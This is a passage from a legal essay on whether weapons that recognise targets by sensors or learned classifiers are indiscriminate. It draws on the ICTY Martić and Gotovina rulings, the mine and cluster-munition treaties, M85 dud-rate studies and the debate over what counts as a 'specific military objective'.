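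Martić's lawyers pointed to military targets in the city, including the Ministry of Defence, which a witness said occupied a site of 300 by 400 metres. That is about 4 per cent of the area of Poje's ellipse. The chance of a rocket opening above the ministry depends on what share of rockets the ellipse is meant to contain, which the judges did not specify. If it contains half of them, the CEP is about 1,000 metres and the chance is roughly 3 per cent. If it contains 95 per cent, the CEP is about 480 metres and the chance is roughly 11 per cent. The Krajina army hit only one target on its list, the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

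The judges found that the Orkan, "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance", could not hit specific targets. They therefore regarded the presence of military targets in Zagreb as irrelevant. But in the next sentence they wrote that the Orkan "is an indiscriminate weapon", without limiting this to that range or to cities. The judgment can therefore be read narrowly, as finding only these launches unlawful, or broadly, as finding the rocket itself unlawful.

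The judges also used the rocket's inaccuracy as evidence of intent. Since Martić knew its effects, they inferred that he had wilfully made the civilian population the object of the attack. They convicted him of attacks on civilians, murder and other crimes for the two days of shelling. Other evidence also suggested intent, since weeks before the attack his army chief, Milan Čeleketić, had told a newspaper that the enemy's weak points were city squares and that civilians went there. The judgment would be a stronger precedent on inaccuracy if the case had involved a commander sincerely trying to hit the ministry.

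### What the appeal upheld

In the ICTY appeal *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008), Martić argued that the Orkan was precise even at its maximum range. His lawyers cited a United Nations military observers' memorandum that gave a typical dispersion ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The appeal judges replied that the memorandum did not explain how those figures were calculated, and that dispersion depends on range. They added that even an ellipse of that size would hardly make the trial finding unreasonable.

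It is risky to read that last remark as a ruling that a scatter of 180 metres is too much. The judges were asking only whether a reasonable trial court could have reached the same conclusion, and they had already accepted Poje's much larger ellipse. As a rule, the remark would set a severe standard. An ellipse of 180 by 165 metres covers less ground than the ministry site, so most rockets aimed at the middle of the site would have opened above it, although some bomblets would have spilled over the edge.

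The appeal judges upheld the finding in words closer to the narrow reading. They described the Orkan as incapable of hitting specific targets "in the circumstances of the case", and wrote elsewhere that the Krajina army had used it "as an indiscriminate weapon". They also dismissed as irrelevant the argument that many armies had similar weapons. What other armies bought and used would matter a good deal, as evidence of customary law, to whether the rocket was unlawful everywhere, but much less to whether these launches were lawful. The judges upheld the convictions for the shelling and Martić's 35-year sentence, which covered a much wider campaign against non-Serbs, as Scoop's *35-Year Jail Term Upheld For Rebel Serb Leader* (2008) reported.

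### The 200-metre margin

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook most of the Krajina and shelled four of its towns, Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. About 600 shells hit Knin on the first day and 300 on the second, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. In 2011 the ICTY trial judges convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina and the police commander Mladen Markač. They reasoned that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been fired at that target, and they treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

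The figure did not come from any witness. As the appeal judges recounted in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), the trial judges had heard three accounts of how accurate the guns were:

- Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, discussed a 155-millimetre shell fired from 14.5 kilometres. Causes internal to the gun and shell could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range. Outside factors, such as wind and air temperature, could each shift it by another 18 to 60 metres.
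- Rajčić, the Croatian army's own artillery chief in the area, gave an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance for a 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres.
- Leslie, a United Nations officer who had been in Knin, considered a first shot within 400 metres of the target acceptable.

On Konings's figures, the total error depends heavily on how it is calculated. If four outside factors each shift the shell by the full 60 metres and every error pushes it the same way, the total with the internal error is 295 metres. If the same errors are independent and engineers combine them in the usual way, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the total is about 130 metres. Both results are for a gun much closer to its target than the guns that fired at Knin from 25 to 27 kilometres away.

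According to the ICTY's transcript, the presiding judge announced in court that all five appeal judges agreed the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-metre standard. The trial judges had not explained where it came from. They applied it to all four towns, although the distance between guns and town varied by as much as eight kilometres. They made no finding about which weapons fired on Obrovac or from where. They also applied the standard to rocket launchers that two witnesses called less accurate than the guns.

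The judges then split three to two on the consequences. The majority held that, without a reliable margin, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target, including military vehicles moving through Knin. Gotovina's lawyers had claimed that a margin of 400 metres would leave only 13 impacts unexplained, and the prosecution had not rebutted this. The majority reversed the finding that the shelling was unlawful, and both men went free.

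Martić's lawyers argued that the Orkan was precise, since a rocket that could not hit the ministry could not lawfully be fired at it. In *Gotovina*, a larger margin of error helped the defence, because a shell that fell among houses might then have been a miss instead of a deliberate shot. The trial judges in *Gotovina* used the margin to work out what the gunners had aimed at, not to decide whether the guns were accurate enough for a town. The appeal judges stated in a footnote that they took no position on whether weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful in particular contexts. They also declined to consider the prosecution's argument that some artillery is inherently indiscriminate in urban areas, because the prosecution had raised it too late.

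### Between 200 metres and a kilometre

*Martić* is good authority that an army may not fire an unguided cluster rocket with a scatter of about a kilometre at single buildings in a crowded city, even if there is a military target within the area of scatter. The ruling probably also covers a missile such as the al-Husayn when the target is a single ministry, although its warhead is different. *Gotovina* does not establish how small an error is acceptable, because the appeal judges did not approve either 200 or 400 metres.

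The tribunal did not rule on the wide range of scatter between those cases. The better approach is to compare the scatter with the size of the target at the intended range, then consider the warhead and what surrounds the target. An Orkan fired from 20 kilometres at an armoured column in open country might be acceptable on all three. If a weapon needs only one genuine lawful use, the Orkan is therefore not indiscriminate by nature, and the trial judges' unqualified statement about it goes too far. Under the ICRC's 2025 wording, it would be indiscriminate by nature if its normal or expected uses included firing at cities from maximum range.

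The judges also did not decide what share of shots may miss. Even in the clearest case, they relied on a distance and never converted it into a probability of hitting the ministry. A limit in metres would not transfer to a classifier, because a classifier's mistakes do not cluster around an aim point.

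## What the treaties on mines and cluster munitions show

A landmine's mistakes, like a classifier's, do not cluster around an aim point. The mine stays where soldiers laid it and explodes under whatever sets it off, so when it kills the wrong person, the error is one of recognition. The ICRC calls victim-activated mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". Governments have been writing rules for such mines since 1907, and in 2008 they wrote rules for shells that search for their own targets. These treaties show how states have dealt with weapons that recognise targets badly.

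### One sensor and one threshold

A pressure mine has one sensor, a plate, and one threshold, the weight that sets it off. Raising the threshold helped the tank classifier in the earlier example because it cut attacks on trucks faster than attacks on tanks. Raising a mine's threshold may spare small children, but it can't spare civilian adults without also sparing soldiers, because they weigh about the same.

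Mines also last longer than loitering munitions, which run out of fuel or battery. A mine can kill a farmer years after the soldiers have gone home. Most of the treaty rules before 1997 deal with this persistence and do not require mines to recognise targets better. According to the ICRC, some rules in the 1907 Hague convention on naval contact mines required mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them, and another restricted where and for what purpose navies could lay them. The convention did not require mines that could tell a warship from a ferry.

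### Placement, fences and time limits

Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set rules for mines on land in 1980. It prohibits their indiscriminate use, which it defines as "any placement" of a mine in one of three situations:

- The mine is not on a military objective or directed against one.
- The method or means of delivery cannot be directed at a specific military objective.
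- The expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

In 1996 the parties adopted a stricter version, *Amended Protocol II* (1996), published by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS). It keeps this definition and extends it to civil wars. It also requires armies to presume, in case of doubt, that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use.

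The definition covers only the laying of the mine, not its explosion. Its second situation resembles clause (b) of Article 51(4), but it concerns only the means of delivery, such as an aircraft scattering mines over a valley, and not the fuse. A soldier who buries a pressure mine by hand on the path to an enemy trench has directed it at a military objective in the protocol's sense, although a civilian could set it off just as easily. The ICRC relies on this focus on laying in its argument about autonomous weapons. Several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine, and the ICRC reasons that an attack with an autonomous weapon likewise begins when someone activates it.

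The 1996 protocol compensates for a mine's inability to tell civilians from soldiers by keeping civilians away from it or limiting how long it stays active. An army may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that have no self-destruct device if it marks and fences the area, has soldiers monitor it, and clears the mines before leaving. It may leave out the fence for up to 72 hours around mines that throw fragments in a narrow arc, if the unit that placed them is close by and keeps civilians out.

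Other hand-laid anti-personnel mines, and all those scattered by aircraft or artillery, must meet two numerical limits. No more than one in ten activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, for instance by draining a battery, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a self-destruct device that fails one time in ten needs a back-up that fails no more than one time in a hundred.

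The treaty thus sets a numerical limit on the failures of a weapon that triggers itself. But the limit governs only how long the mine's errors can continue. In the first 30 days, every victim may be a civilian without the mine breaching the limit. The protocol is even more lenient on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

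### Mines that people set off

By 1997 an overwhelming majority of states considered these rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines. The Ottawa Convention of that year bans the weapon completely, including its production, stockpiling and transfer. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The 1996 protocol had said "primarily designed". According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, Austria took "primarily" to mean only that anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it, do not count as anti-personnel mines. The Ottawa negotiators dropped "primarily" and wrote that exception into the text.

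The ban depends on what sets the mine off. A fragmentation charge is lawful if a soldier watches the path and fires it by hand, but it becomes a banned mine if the soldier connects it to a tripwire and leaves. In the terms used for autonomous weapons, the treaty prohibits one target profile, "a person", when no human makes the final decision.

The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, although a mine triggered by 150 kilograms will go off under an ambulance as well as an armoured car. The ban therefore can't rest only on a weapon's inability to distinguish civilians from the military. The preamble, reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, points to the victims, "mostly innocent and defenceless civilians and especially children". The ICRC sees a wider pattern of states protecting people more strictly than objects,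 and partly for this reason it proposes banning autonomous weapons aimed at people.

### Shells that search for a vehicle

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and releases smaller explosives called submunitions. These harm civilians during an attack because they cover a wide area, and afterwards because some fail to explode and lie in fields until somebody touches them. In 2007 a group of states began negotiating a ban outside the CCW, which led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.

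The convention bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then exempts any munition that, in order to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the dangers of unexploded submunitions, meets all of five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
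- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example through a battery that runs out.

The third condition is a requirement for automatic target recognition. States that were banning a class of weapon as harmful to civilians decided that a submunition was more acceptable if it looked for its own target. But the requirement is weak. It applies to what the submunition is designed to do and sets no minimum success rate. It also refers to a "target object" rather than a "military objective", the term used in the 1996 mine protocol, so a device that reliably found lorries of every kind could satisfy it. Legal commentators cited by the ICRC do read the word "object" as limiting the exemption to weapons against vehicles and equipment, which would exclude weapons that seek out people.

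*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how the exempted weapons work. The 155 BONUS, a Swedish and French artillery shell, releases two submunitions high above the target area. Each submunition unfolds small wings and spins 15 times a second while falling at 45 metres a second. Its sensors sweep about 32,000 square metres of ground in less than four seconds. An infrared sensor measures heat, and on the Mark II version a laser measures the shape of objects below. The submunition does not fire at an object that is too high, too low or too wide, or whose heat signature does not match the stored profile. If both readings match, an explosive charge forges a metal dish into a slug and drives it through the vehicle's thin roof armour. A submunition that finds no matching target destroys itself.

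Engineers wrote this profile, so a lawyer can in principle read its limits, as with a mine. But the third condition does not require a written profile, and a submunition with a learned classifier would also be "designed to detect and engage a single target object".

Jenzen-Jones applied the conditions to five such munitions and found that two are cluster munitions under the convention and three are not.

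| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Status under the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (German shell) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Exempt |
| 155 BONUS (Swedish and French shell) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Exempt |
| M898 SADARM (US shell) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Exempt |
| CBU-105 (US guided bomb) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Banned |
| RBK-500 SPBE (Russian bomb) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Banned |

All five meet the third condition, so the number and weight of the submunitions decide the result. The CBU-105 is banned even though it reaches its release point more accurately than any of the others. The Russian submunition is banned in a bomb that holds fifteen but would be allowed in an existing rocket that holds five. Critics quoted by Jenzen-Jones call these limits largely arbitrary. Fewer submunitions still mean fewer mistakes per shell, whatever the quality of the sensors.

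Sensor-fuzed submunitions have often been poor at recognising targets. Recent models do better, but older ones still in service have only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles. Early SADARM submunitions also performed worse in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, a weakness also seen in Shaya's radar experiments. US forces fired 108 SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003, each carrying two submunitions, and counted 48 vehicles destroyed. That is fewer than one vehicle for every four submunitions, but it doesn't give a false positive rate, because the count leaves out what the other 168 submunitions fired at, if anything.

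Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six airstrikes in Yemen in which the Saudi-led coalition used the banned CBU-105. A woman and two children were injured in their homes in the port of Hodaida, and at least two civilians were wounded near the village of al-Amar. A spokesperson for the manufacturer, Textron, called the weapon "intelligent" and said that it was made to target armoured vehicles, but researchers found no sign of armoured vehicles at any of the strike sites. The strikes show that a crew can drop a target-seeking weapon where there are no targets, and that its recognition software then does not protect the people there. They do not prove that the sensors mistook houses for tanks, since submunitions that find no target explode anyway when they self-destruct.

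### One per cent in tests, ten per cent in Lebanon

The Convention on Cluster Munitions might have set a maximum failure rate instead of listing features. During the negotiations, several governments and manufacturers wanted to exempt bomblets without sensors if they had a self-destruct device or if no more than 1 per cent failed to explode. In June 2008 the United States adopted the 1 per cent limit as policy, to apply to its exports and, from 2019, to its own forces.

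The strongest example for this position was the M85, an Israeli bomblet of about 300 grams with a self-destruct device to back up its impact fuse. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) report in *M85* that the British army fired 102,802 of them in Iraq in 2003 on the assumption that 0.74 per cent, or about 760, would fail. An ordnance specialist who surveyed the area afterwards usually found two or three duds, and sometimes four, for each shell of 49 bomblets. At that rate, between 4,000 and 8,000 duds would have been left on the ground.

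King and colleagues measured the failure rate more carefully after Israel used the M85 in southern Lebanon in 2006. They identified 19 sites where M85s had landed, studied six in detail and could calculate a rate for three. The rates were at least 9.6 per cent, 11.5 per cent and 12.2 per cent. In Norwegian trials the year before the study appeared, 104 of 9,408 M85s failed, or 1.11 per cent.

The Lebanese figures come from a small and biased sample. Clearance teams reported sites because they had found duds there, so the sample would miss any site where every bomblet exploded, and the researchers did not claim to have found an average. But they also left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including these would have raised the rates. The ground was mostly hard and the Israeli gunners were under little pressure, which would tend to reduce the number of duds. At the other three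 sites, the researchers could not calculate a rate but were confident that it was well above 1 per cent. These findings are hard to reconcile with a true rate near 1 per cent.

The trials misled mainly because of where they took place. The Norwegian range was flat, hard gravel, on which an impact fuse nearly always works. The self-destruct device had a chance to act in only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets, and it failed in nine of those. The other 95 duds had never armed, and an unarmed M85 cannot self-destruct. The main fuse and its back-up therefore shared a cause of failure, so their failure rates could not be multiplied as if they were independent. In Lebanon many of the duds were damaged before they could arm, for instance when they were forced out of the shell or collided with other bomblets. More gunpowder also caused more failures, because it made the shell spin faster, and the failure rate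 rose to 1.47 per cent at the highest charge in the trials.

King and colleagues argued that a treaty limit of 1 per cent on failure rates would be impossible to verify and would not help civilians much, because armies fire so many bomblets. Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds. The negotiators in 2008 chose features that an inspector can mostly confirm by counting, weighing and opening up the weapon. The third condition is an exception, because nobody can tell by looking at a submunition how well it detects a target.

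The 1 per cent standard did not last as policy either. A November 2017 directive lets US forces use munitions that exceed it, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. The United States later gave Ukraine shells with older bomblets that have no self-destruct device. The demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid estimated from its clearance work that at least 20 per cent of these bomblets fail (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*).

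Test results may not predict how well a learned classifier performs in battle. The M85 bomblet's failure rate was about ten times higher in use than in a large trial, even though a bomblet has only to explode on landing, which is a simpler task than recognising a target. An accuracy figure from a manufacturer's own test set therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as the M85's trial result. How states should test classifiers is a question for weapons reviews.

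### Old law or new law

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions support two opposite arguments about weapons that recognise targets by machine learning, which no treaty mentions. The first is that the treaties confirmed that mines and cluster munitions were already unlawful because they could not distinguish civilians from military targets, so a classifier that cannot do this is unlawful too. The second is that states needed new treaties because the general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not cover mines and cluster munitions, so it does not cover learned classifiers either.

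The preambles favour the first argument. Ottawa's bases the convention partly on the principle "that a distinction must be made between civilians and combatants", and the cluster convention's refers to the same principle. The trial judges in the Zagreb case also called a cluster rocket an indiscriminate weapon without relying on any treaty about it. But a treaty based on a principle can go further than the principle does. Ottawa's preamble also cites the rule against unnecessary suffering, which does not concern telling soldiers from civilians.

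The operative articles support the second argument. Protocol II regulates how armies may lay anti-personnel mines, which would make no sense if the mines were already prohibited in every situation. States could also postpone compliance with the 1996 technical standards for up to nine years. The ICRC holds that the ban on indiscriminate attacks does not depend on feasibility, yet the same protocol requires safety devices on scattered anti-vehicle mines only where feasible. The Ottawa and cluster conventions let parties keep some of the banned weapons for training, and both exempt weapons that recognise targets no better, or not much better, than the ones they ban.

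This disagreement surfaced in January 2026, when experts working on a text about autonomous weapons considered a clause that would let states acquire prohibited systems for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair said the clause came from the cluster convention. Other participants objected that the cluster convention created a new ban, whereas the new text would let states keep weapons that humanitarian law already prohibits.

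The ICRC accepts much of this, writing that states have used treaties to balance a weapon's military usefulness against its risks, including for weapons that the general rules do not ban outright. Mines also fit badly with its 2025 wording, under which a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if even one of its normal uses is indiscriminate. Armies have commonly laid anti-personnel mines in open, unfenced country, so by that test the mines were unlawful in themselves long before 1997. The 1996 protocol would then have been regulating a weapon that nobody could lawfully use. The 2022 wording avoids this problem, because a fenced and guarded minefield is a genuine use in which the army can keep civilians out.

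The second argument still does not show that only a treaty can ban a weapon. Biological weapons, for example, are banned both by their own treaty and by the general rule, because they are indiscriminate by nature. A treaty may restate the general rule, extend it or do both. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions mostly extended it. The rule already prohibited many ways of using these weapons, and the treaties replaced judgements about particular attacks with a ban on the whole class.

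A weapon that uses a learned classifier is therefore not unlawful merely because it makes mistakes. An anti-vehicle mine cannot tell a civilian car from a military vehicle, but it is legal where no treaty rule forbids its placement. However, this comparison supports the legality of only some autonomous weapons. A mine does not move, so the army that lays it knows where it will explode and can fence the spot. An army that sends a drone to search a district knows much less about where it will strike. The precedent applies to the drone only if the army can confine it to an area and a period in which civilians are as unlikely to be present as in a guarded minefield.

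### States that have left

Five countries near Russia have left the Ottawa Convention, citing the security situation since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The convention had 166 parties shortly before the first exits took effect.

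Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, six months after giving notice. That month Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country was considering leaving it too, as the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reported.

The exits weaken the first argument. A state can leave a treaty by giving notice, but it cannot leave a customary rule that way. These governments evidently believed they would gain something by withdrawing, which they would not if the general rule already banned anti-personnel mines. Five threatened states cannot settle what custom requires, and they may have the law wrong. But a ban based on the general rule would need other states to respond that withdrawal changes nothing, whereas the main legal objections have been about treaty procedure.

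The Ottawa Convention does not let a state withdraw in the middle of an armed conflict, so Ukraine says it has "suspended" the convention for the duration of the war. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reply that the convention allows no suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Neither side treats the dispute over the convention as irrelevant on the ground that the general rule against indiscriminate weapons would ban the mines anyway.

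Lithuania's reasons for leaving the cluster convention are a greater problem for the second argument. Its notice of withdrawal cited "significant advancements" in the technology and self-destruct mechanisms that it said reduce the humanitarian concerns. Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study in September 2025 to rebut this, and wrote in *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) that no new cluster munition meaningfully alters the study's conclusions. But Lithuania defended the weapon as safer, which suggests it thought some legal or moral limits on unreliable bomblets would still apply after it left the treaty. The alternatives that Norwegian People's Aid recommended to governments included sensor-fuzed weapons, which choose their own targets.

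The five states that left the Ottawa Convention remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so their armies must fence and guard the anti-personnel mines they lay or make sure the mines meet the 30-day and 120-day limits. They also remain bound by the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A field of unmarked, long-lived mines near a village is still unlawful for them, as it was before 1997, but a guarded minefield on a closed stretch of border has become lawful again. If anti-personnel mines were indiscriminate by nature, the border minefield would be unlawful too.

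## One target or a class of targets

A soldier who lays an anti-vehicle mine in a mountain pass does not know which tank will set it off, and someone who launches a loitering munition to look for tanks does not know which one it will attack. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at "a specific military objective". If that phrase means a particular tank that a person has picked out, a weapon that finds its own targets breaks the rule even with a perfect classifier. If "enemy tanks in this valley" is specific enough, the weapon may be lawful, depending on how well it recognises those tanks.

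The advocacy group Article 36 explains the difference by what the attacker specifies. A gunner chooses a place and a time, having judged that the target will be there. The user of a weapon with a target profile instead describes the target, usually as a "type of thing", and sensor readings determine where and when the weapon strikes.

### Two readings of "specific"

In November 2022 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought together 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities. Bruun and colleagues report that the experts disagreed about the meaning of "specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken it to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target, but the commentaries on Additional Protocol I do not explain "specific". Some experts thought that an autonomous weapon, too, must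 have one specific target. Others thought that the phrase could cover a "class of objectives", so that an army could use a weapon to attack any tank in the class it was programmed to target. They agreed only that a specific military objective is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission".

The experts also disagreed about what the user has to foresee. Some thought it enough to know the type of target and the area, while others wanted the user to know the exact place and time of the strike as well. They spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed, so the record does not show which governments hold which view.

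The narrow reading ensures that a person has identified the target before the weapon hits it, but it would prohibit many weapons that armies and navies have used for decades. The crew of a warship switches a close-in gun to automatic before the enemy has fired, so nobody has identified the missile it will shoot down. The same is true of active protection systems on armoured vehicles and of the sensor-fuzed shells that the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts. The group Article 36, which wants strict rules for all such systems, accepts that certain anti-missile weapons have caused little concern. This practice is good evidence that states do not read "specific" narrowly.

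The broad reading also needs a limit. "Enemy tanks" is a class, but a weapon that could attack them anywhere in a country for a month would be carrying out something very like a mission. The class becomes specific only when the user limits the weapon to a particular place and period.

### Targets that nobody has seen yet

The United States has defended the broad reading most fully. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the CCW talks, it described three ways of using autonomous functions:

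- An operator spots an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile at it, and the missile finds the system by comparing its radio emissions with a stored library.
- The software assesses a possible target, and the operator weighs that assessment with other information before deciding whether to attack.
- A commander activates a weapon that will select targets the commander does not yet know about.

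The paper's examples of the third use are an active protection system waiting for rockets and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. It describes two ways a commander could respect distinction without having a particular target in mind. One is to intend to attack things that will be military objectives if they appear, such as incoming projectiles, with a weapon that selects them reliably enough. The other is to identify an area as a military objective and deploy the weapon against it, for instance to divert enemy forces from that area. In *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) the United States repeated both, adding that the operator need not have expressly intended to strike "a specific target or group of targets".

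The first argument is sound but incomplete. It makes the weapon's lawfulness depend on its reliability, and the 2019 paper accepts that a weapon that struck civilian objects at random would appear to be inherently indiscriminate. But the paper never explains the word "specific". It takes its statement of distinction from the US *Law of War Manual*, which refers simply to "military objectives". The United States also uses the protocol's definition of an indiscriminate attack, which contains the word "specific", so it still needs to interpret that word.

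The comparison with mines does not fully settle whether a weapon must be directed at one specific target or may be directed at a class of targets, because the clause in the 1996 mines protocol on where a mine may be placed omits the word "specific". The comparison does show that states thought a weapon could be directed against tanks that nobody had yet seen.

The second argument is weaker. A mountain pass can be a military objective because of its location, and an army may shell it to keep the enemy out. A farmer's lorry in the pass is still a civilian object. If a shell aimed at the pass damages the lorry, the damage is incidental, but a drone that dives on the lorry has selected it as a target. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a SIPRI study, report that some states presume that anyone or anything inside a defined zone of heavy fighting, or "kill box", is a legitimate target. Other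 states and campaign groups question whether this is legal. A weapon used under this presumption would not have to recognise anything, so the presumption cannot be a way of satisfying distinction.

The United States also argues that a weapon that attacks enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a marked minefield or artillery fire on the same ground. Choosing that weapon might then even be a legally required precaution. This is plausible for a mountain pass in wartime, but it does not follow for a district where the army would never have laid mines or fired artillery.

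### Several tanks in one town

Those who favoured the narrow reading at the workshop cited Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I. It classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if the attacker treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. Lawyers usually explain this provision as a response to the area bombing of the Second World War, when air forces bombed whole districts because they contained several factories and railway yards.

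Suppose that three enemy tanks are somewhere in a search area of four square kilometres of empty steppe. Article 51(5)(a) does not apply, because there is no concentration of civilians. This limit supports the broad reading. If every attack already needed one identified object, the drafters would have had little reason to prohibit treating separate objectives as one only where civilians are concentrated.

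If the area is a town and the tanks stand in different streets, the answer depends on the weapon. An army that covered all four square kilometres with rockets would clearly violate the provision. A munition with one warhead that searches the town and dives on the first tank it finds strikes a single objective and does not hit the streets in between, so its use is hard to describe as a bombardment that treats the three tanks as a single objective.

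A drone that carries several missiles and moves from tank to tank is harder to judge. Boulanin and colleagues describe two possible interpretations. Under one, a weapon may not attack distinct targets in a single mission without authorisation or guidance from its user. Under the other, it may attack them without either if they are part of a larger, coherent objective, perhaps an armoured company holding the town. The organisation Article 36 takes the stricter view that a weapon should not proceed from one attack to the next without a new legal judgement by a person.

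Article 51(5)(a) protects the people who live between the military objectives. A weapon that struck only tanks would not endanger them as area bombing did, though its blast might still hurt those nearby. But if the classifier also labels delivery vans as tanks, everyone driving in the search area is at risk, and the attack starts to resemble the area bombing that the drafters outlawed. The article should therefore prohibit searching a populated area with a weapon that cannot reliably tell tanks from the traffic around them. Even then, the fault lies in the commander's decision to search a town, and the same munition might be lawful over the steppe.

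### Why a tank suits a fixed profile

A tank is a military objective by nature, but some objects become military objectives only by their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the examples of a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel that houses troops.

| Object | What makes it a military objective | What a sensor detects |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Its nature, because it was built for combat | A tank |
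| Hill | Its location, for example overlooking a supply route | A hill |
| Bridge about to be crossed | Its purpose, meaning the enemy's plan for it | A bridge |
| Hotel housing troops | Its use, for as long as the troops stay | A building |

The sensor reading roughly matches the legal reason for the attack only in the first row. In the other rows, the reason depends on a plan, a position or a temporary occupant, and it can disappear while the object looks the same.

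The ICRC therefore argues that autonomous weapons should be used only against targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. It adds that military objectives by nature are usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A utility truck, unlike a tank, is also presumed to be in civilian use in case of doubt.

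Most of the experts in Stockholm agreed that objectives by nature cause fewer problems, but they did not agree that attacking the other kinds with autonomous weapons is always unlawful. One argued that what matters is whether a target can be translated into technical indicators. This seems right, and it slightly widens the range of suitable targets beyond objectives by nature. A civilian pick-up truck with a rocket launcher bolted to the back is an objective by use, but a sensor could detect the rockets as they leave the launcher. It would then be detecting the use that makes the truck a target, and only while the firing lasted.

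Tanks are an imperfect category too. A burnt-out tank looks much like a working one from some angles, but attacking it usually offers no military advantage. A profile written for the enemy's armoured vehicles may also fit those of a peacekeeping force. The ICRC claims only that the military contribution of objects such as tanks varies less.

### A tank column and a bus

In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance drone finds a dozen enemy tanks driving in a close column through open country. The commander launches a loitering munition with a target profile for tanks and confines it for 20 minutes to a strip 10 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide along the road.

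The two readings hardly differ here. The commander has identified the column, and it makes no legal difference whether the munition hits the third tank or the seventh. A gunner who shells a column does not choose which tank to hit either.

Now suppose the column turns off before the munition arrives, and the munition finds a lone tank from another enemy unit. Under the narrow reading, the strike is unlawful because nobody had identified this tank. But the tank is a military objective by nature, and destroying it puts no civilian at greater risk than an attack on the column would have. The narrow reading would protect only the tank's crew, whom any gunner with a view of the road could lawfully attack.

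The munition's sensors recognise tanks but cannot distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed models such as the T-72. Limiting the attack to enemy tanks therefore depends on the choice of strip, and the commander has to know whose tanks are on that road during those 20 minutes. The commander also has to consider whether the column will reach a village and whether a crew might try to surrender, since a tank profile covers neither.

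In the second case, a reconnaissance drone films soldiers boarding a city bus for the front at nine o'clock. While it carries them, the bus is a military objective by use. The commander launches a munition programmed to recognise this bus by its colour and the number painted on its roof. The munition loses the bus in traffic and finds it again at ten, when the bus is bringing evacuees back from a front-line town.

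A strike at ten would hit a civilian object full of civilians, even though the classifier had recognised the right bus. The strike would also satisfy the narrow reading, because the weapon would attack the one particular object a person had identified. The commander's mistake would be relying at ten on information that was true at nine. Requiring a single identified target would not protect the evacuees, but a time limit of a few minutes might.

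If the bus is driving back empty to collect more soldiers, some lawyers would call it a military objective by purpose, because the enemy intends to use it again. They may be right, but that classification depends on the enemy's plans, which a camera cannot record. A profile that matched any bus would be worse, since most buses never carry soldiers.

### When the attack begins

The commander in the bus case judged the target at launch, and the weapon struck an hour later. Whether that judgement came before the attack or during it depends on when the attack began. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as violence against the enemy, in offence or defence, but does not specify when an attack starts.

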